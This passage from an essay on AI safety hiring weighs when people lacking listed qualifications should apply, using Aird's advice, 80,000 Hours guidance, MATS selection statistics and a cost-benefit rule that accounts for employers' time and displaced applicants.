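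Coffman and colleagues accept that their remedy works best for qualifications an employer can count, such as years of experience or completed projects, and only if the employer has a minimum in mind. They still think employers with complicated standards can be much clearer. Their example is the University of Houston, where one department expects candidates for tenure to have a book accepted by a reputable press and at least four articles or chapters. The university leaves the quality of the work to judgement, but a lecturer with two articles knows that she should wait.

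The World Economic Forum quotes similar advice from Coffman, who suggests giving examples of what "demonstrated excellence" might look like. A safety team could describe what three or four recent hires, including one with no background in machine learning, had done before applying. Readers could then compare themselves with real people, and the team would not have to invent a threshold it doesn't use. Some readers would probably treat the examples as another list of requirements, though, and not apply because they resembled none of the hires.

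## When is it worth applying without the listed qualifications, and who bears the cost?

Few AI safety employers say exactly how qualified an applicant must be, so someone who lacks some of the listed qualifications usually has to guess at her chances. Michael Aird's *Don't think, just apply! (usually)* (2022) argues that she shouldn't spend long guessing. Aird, who has served on several hiring committees, points out that a first application form often takes only 30 to 120 minutes, and that people can easily spend that long deciding whether to fill it in.

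He also thinks offers are too unpredictable for applicants to gain much by wondering whether they'd get one. In 2019 he applied for about 20 very different roles and received two offers, both for work he hadn't expected to suit him. One employer changed what it was looking for to hire him.

Aird suggests about 20 applications a year for someone looking for work, and about five for someone who isn't. He thinks 50 is probably too many, though he admits the figures feel made up. Filling in the first form for 20 jobs would take between 10 and 40 hours. He would leave the harder thinking until an employer sets a work test lasting many hours or makes an offer.

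Whether 20 applications are enough depends on each one's chance of success. Aird received one offer for every ten applications. *How to actually get a job*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts the chance at about 1% for a typical listing on a job board. If the applications were independent, 20 of them would give an 88% chance of at least one offer at Aird's rate, but only 18% at the job-board rate. The true chances are lower because the same weakness can lead to repeated rejections.

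Rejection can have some value, too. In Coffman and colleagues' rule, the payoff from applying and being rejected (A0) may exceed the value of not applying (A). A commenter with long experience of hiring wrote under Aird's post that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy searches its past applicants when it has new jobs to fill, and has hired people it once turned down. The 80,000 Hours staff member who wrote *High-impact roles hire differently. Here's what you need to know* got a job at one organisation because another had rejected him and passed on his name. These benefits mostly go to people who came close, though. Someone rejected at the first application form learns little, since most applicants are rejected there.

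### The odds at MATS

MATS has published unusually detailed figures on its selection. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows the summer 2026 round from first form to offer:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Applied to particular mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 24% |
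| Ranked by at least one mentor team | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

MATS typically accepts 5% of applicants, so 20 people apply for every place. If each spends two hours on the initial application form, the top of MATS's estimate, together they spend 40 hours on it for each place filled.

The later stages take more time. An applicant who blogs as yeedrag logged 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to MATS, including 18 on mentors' questions, a coding test and a work test. If every applicant in summer 2026 had spent two hours on the first form, and those who reached the mentor stage had spent another 18, the total would have been about 150 hours per offer.

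An average applicant can use the same figure. Given those time requirements, she should expect to spend between eight and nine hours, because she will probably be rejected before the most time-consuming part. With a 5.7% chance of an offer, applying is worthwhile if a place is worth at least 150 hours of effort (just under four weeks of full-time work) more to her than her alternative. Many people who want to change careers would value a place at more than that.

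The 5.7% acceptance rate is an average, and few applicants' chances are close to it. In an overview of its selection data, MATS (2026) reports that, among the applicants who reached mentors, mentors ranked almost none from the lowest deciles by application score. A person with a weak record therefore has a chance far below 5.7%, and someone with a strong record has a much better one. The acceptance rate alone gives a hesitant reader little evidence of which group she is in.

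The same overview supports Aird's claim that offers are hard to predict. MATS calls selection from applications "fundamentally noisy". Application materials explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Coding test scores helped predict who got in but were unrelated to those ratings. These comparisons cover only admitted applicants, and a test can look useless within a group it helped select. Even so, an applicant shouldn't read much into one rejection.

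MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. MATS suggests that people who came close last time may be more likely to return, so a second attempt probably doesn't double anyone's chances. Some may also have improved at research between rounds.

### Applicants with unusual backgrounds

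The applicant with no machine-learning experience who got into MATS's autumn 2026 round spent 35 to 40 hours applying. Eight of the nine mentor teams and two other fellowships rejected this applicant, who also did badly on the coding test. The ninth team, at OpenAI, made an offer after a 25-minute interview.

But the applicant had a first-authored paper on automated planning and two joint first-authored mathematics papers, and was working as a software engineering intern at a well-known company. That is the record of an experienced young researcher from a neighbouring field, not of an underqualified applicant. Rejected applicants with weaker records seldom write about the 40 hours they spent, so readers mostly see the cases that ended well.

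MATS's scoring method for summer 2026 gave less credit for research experience that was further from its mentors' work. For its largest track, research skill made up half of an applicant's score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS then multiplied the research part by 1 if the experience was directly relevant, 0.85 if it was adjacent, and 0.6 if it was distant. A physicist with superb but distant research could lose a fifth of the maximum total score, and would have to make it up elsewhere.

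The scores missed some people whom mentors wanted. According to MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, 15 people advanced only because they had done well in a separate process run by one mentor, Neel Nanda, and mentors ranked 60% of them. Nanda had already picked them out, so the high share isn't surprising, and nobody yet knows how well they did as fellows. Another 14 people advanced through a special route connected with the coding test. Mentors ranked about 36% of them, compared with almost none of the 14 lowest scorers who advanced normally.

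These candidates all showed some sign of ability that the main score had undervalued. MATS advises applicants to make such signs visible, for example through blog posts, open-source projects or published research. 80,000 Hours gives similar advice, citing its search for a web engineer. Most applicants filled in the form, but one who was still at school and had little formal experience sent a redesigned version of a quiz on the charity's website and immediately became one of the top couple of candidates.

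Applications take time that could go into a project like that. Someone who has had 15 quick rejections would probably gain more from spending a weekend on work she can show to several employers than from a sixteenth application. However, *When in doubt, apply*, a guide for people seeking jobs and grants in effective altruism (the movement to do as much good as possible), recommends applying as a low-effort way to test whether the work suits them. That argument is strongest for people who reach a work test, which at a grant-making organisation might involve assessing a sample grant.

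80,000 Hours estimates that people find 30–50% of jobs through connections. One of its advisers writes in *How to have an impact when the job market is not cooperating* that organisations commonly hold closed rounds, considering only a few people suggested by their contacts. An outsider who answers every advert will still miss those jobs, but she may have no other way to become known, which is a reason to apply for some of the advertised ones.

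### Do people know their own limits?

So a hesitant reader has to assess her own qualifications. An 80,000 Hours staff member and a job seeker disagreed on the Effective Altruism Forum about how well people can do this.

The job seeker had applied to organisations large and small, and most had told her that they received 300 to 400 applications. She wrote that if she were ever hiring, she might tell people who weren't confident not to apply. She later said she had exaggerated out of frustration, but she still thought that people who doubt their fit may be the best judges of it, and that employers shouldn't second-guess them.

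The staff member replied that people are bad at judging their own fit, and that women, people from ethnic minorities and people with certain personality types are more likely to rule themselves out. She also said that when hiring she cared more about transferable skills, such as judgement and organisation, than about skills specific to the role. Role-specific skills are easier to describe in an advert, so they take up more of the list than they should. Each of her five hiring rounds had drawn between 91 and 137 applicants.

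Her point about transferable skills is the stronger one. It is about misjudging the hiring bar, which candidates can do no matter how well they know their own limits.

To support her claim about self-doubt, the staff member cited 80,000 Hours' *My experience with imposter syndrome*, a colleague's collection of seven stories. The colleague almost never applied for important roles she thought she might not get, and she turned down a chance to make grants for reducing the risk of nuclear winter. After therapy, she began asking for frank feedback and learned that she was very good at project management and data analysis, and a good but not phenomenal researcher. She had badly underrated herself, but some of her doubts were justified, and she needed evidence about her own work to tell which.

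80,000 Hours believes underconfidence is more common than overconfidence among the people it meets. That may be true of people who seek careers advice but not of applicants for a fashionable post. Its adviser reports that most of her job offers over a couple of years were for posts she knew about but hadn't planned to apply for until the hiring manager contacted her. Each time, somebody who knew of her had suggested her name, which is stronger encouragement than any line in a job advert can give.

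### What an extra application costs an employer

Aird guesses that employers would welcome more applicants who have at least a 2% chance of being a great fit and at least a 10% chance of accepting an offer. He estimates that marking a two-hour work test takes about ten minutes. At those rates, an employer would mark 50 tests for each great fit, which would take a little over eight hours. If only one in ten great fits accepted an offer, the employer would need about 83 hours of marking for each one who did.

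An excellent colleague is well worth eight hours of an employer's time, and even 83 hours may be worth it for a senior post. The employer could mark fewer tests by rejecting the weakest applicants on their forms, but it would also have to interview some people. The 50 candidates would spend 100 hours in total taking the tests. Employers in this field usually pay people for long tests but not for filling in forms, so applicants bear most of the burden when an employer encourages a wide range of people to apply.

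*When in doubt, apply* sets a higher standard than Aird does, advising people to apply only if there is more than a 25% chance that they would take the job. It agrees with him that applicants needn't worry about wasting an employer's time, because employers can decide for themselves whether an application is worth considering. The one exception it notes is that an offer to someone who will probably decline can keep the runner-up waiting.

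One of Aird's readers warned applicants against wasting employers' time and flooding them with applications. Aird thought this concern was only slightly true, because a clearly bad application takes very little time to handle in a well-run process. The reader answered that the time spent on such applications may not be the main problem. A large number of applications also leaves less attention for the good ones, and the employer will discard some of those by mistake. This risk is probably greatest when many applications are middling, because those take longest to tell apart from good ones.

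Application numbers have grown since that exchange. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of hiring in the field, finds that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and that some receive thousands of applications per round, which leaves reviewers very little time for each. In its advert for a *Hiring Associate*, the research institute GovAI describes the puzzle of finding "the top 30 candidates from 15,000 applications", or one in 500. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* records a rise from 1,296 completed applications in one round to 2,210 in the next, the summer 2026 round, for which MATS shortened its form. Interest in AI safety was growing anyway, so the shorter form may have had little to do with the rise. But an employer that makes applying take less effort can easily attract more applicants and so lower each one's chance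 of success.

AI has further reduced the effort of applying. MATS's *B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that a detection program flagged at least one answer as AI-generated from 772 of the 2,104 applicants whose text it could check, or 37%. On the most widely answered question, mentors later ranked 5.1% of the applicants whose answers were flagged, compared with 9.7% of those whose answers were classed as human. The detector makes mistakes, particularly with people who use AI to polish their English, and MATS can't say whether reviewers disliked the style or the answers were worse. A candidate who uses AI to submit twice as many applications may therefore gain less than she expects.

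In its summer 2026 round, MATS also used language models to screen the first forms and score the materials of everyone who got through. Hopeless applications therefore take up almost no reviewers' time, and the worry becomes that automated scoring might miss able people.

Few employers seem to have responded by limiting applications, though Anthropic requires a 12-month wait between attempts. MATS considered limiting how many mentor teams a person may apply to, but its *B9 — Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* found no strong case for a limit. Mentors ranked 19% of people who applied to three to five teams and 27% of those who applied to 11 to 15. MATS attributes the difference mainly to strong candidates applying more widely. However, its statistical model gives the number of teams more weight than the quality score, so applying widely may help more than MATS suggests.

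### When one person's place is another's rejection

A person deciding whether to apply considers her own time, effort and prospects. Horton and Vasserman point out in *Job-Seekers Send Too Many Applications* that she leaves out what the employer would gain from hiring her and how her application affects other applicants' chances. For *Reducing congestion in labor markets*, Horton, Vasserman and Watt (2024) ran a field experiment in an online labour market, capping the number of applicants but letting employers lift the cap with one click. They found that some openings receive far too many applications.

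If a programme has 120 places and will fill all of them, accepting one applicant means rejecting another. The first applicant's gain and the second's loss roughly cancel out, unless the first does the work better. 80,000 Hours says that someone who wins a job and performs worse than the next-best applicant would have done has a negative impact. Its later article on hiring makes the same point from the employer's side: "I only want you to get hired if you're actually the best candidate."

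A version of the earlier rule takes this into account. Let D be the amount by which the applicant's work would be worth more than that of the person the employer would otherwise choose, averaged over the cases in which she is hired. If e is the employer's cost of assessing her, then her application does good overall when

P·D > c + e

Suppose she has a 2% chance, spends two hours on the form and takes up ten minutes of the employer's time. D must then be worth at least 108 hours of work. She would have to be only about 3% better than the runner-up in a two-year job, but over 20% better in a three-month fellowship. By this standard, speculative applications are easier to justify for long jobs than for short programmes.

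D can also be negative. An employer that often picks the wrong person will sometimes hire her over somebody better, and MATS's results suggest such mistakes are common. This is why 80,000 Hours sees no point in using salesmanship to get a job that one won't do well. An honest application from someone who lacks a listed qualification is much less worrying, because the employer can see what is missing and decide whether it matters.

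One of Aird's readers wondered whether he should apply at all, since he was financially secure and would stay motivated without a job in the field. He thought the person he displaced might run out of money and leave the field, or even go to work on making AI more powerful. Aird answered that an employer's first choice is often much better than its second, and that candidates who narrowly miss out often get another good offer at about the same time. He had also seen organisations leave a post empty when nobody met their standard, and hire an extra person when two candidates did.

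When employers behave like that, the number of places isn't fixed, and an able applicant can add to the field without pushing anyone out. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives some support for this, reporting that several fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, even though they reject nearly everyone who applies. It also reports, from anecdotal evidence, that many openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. More applicants help such an employer only if some of them can do the job.
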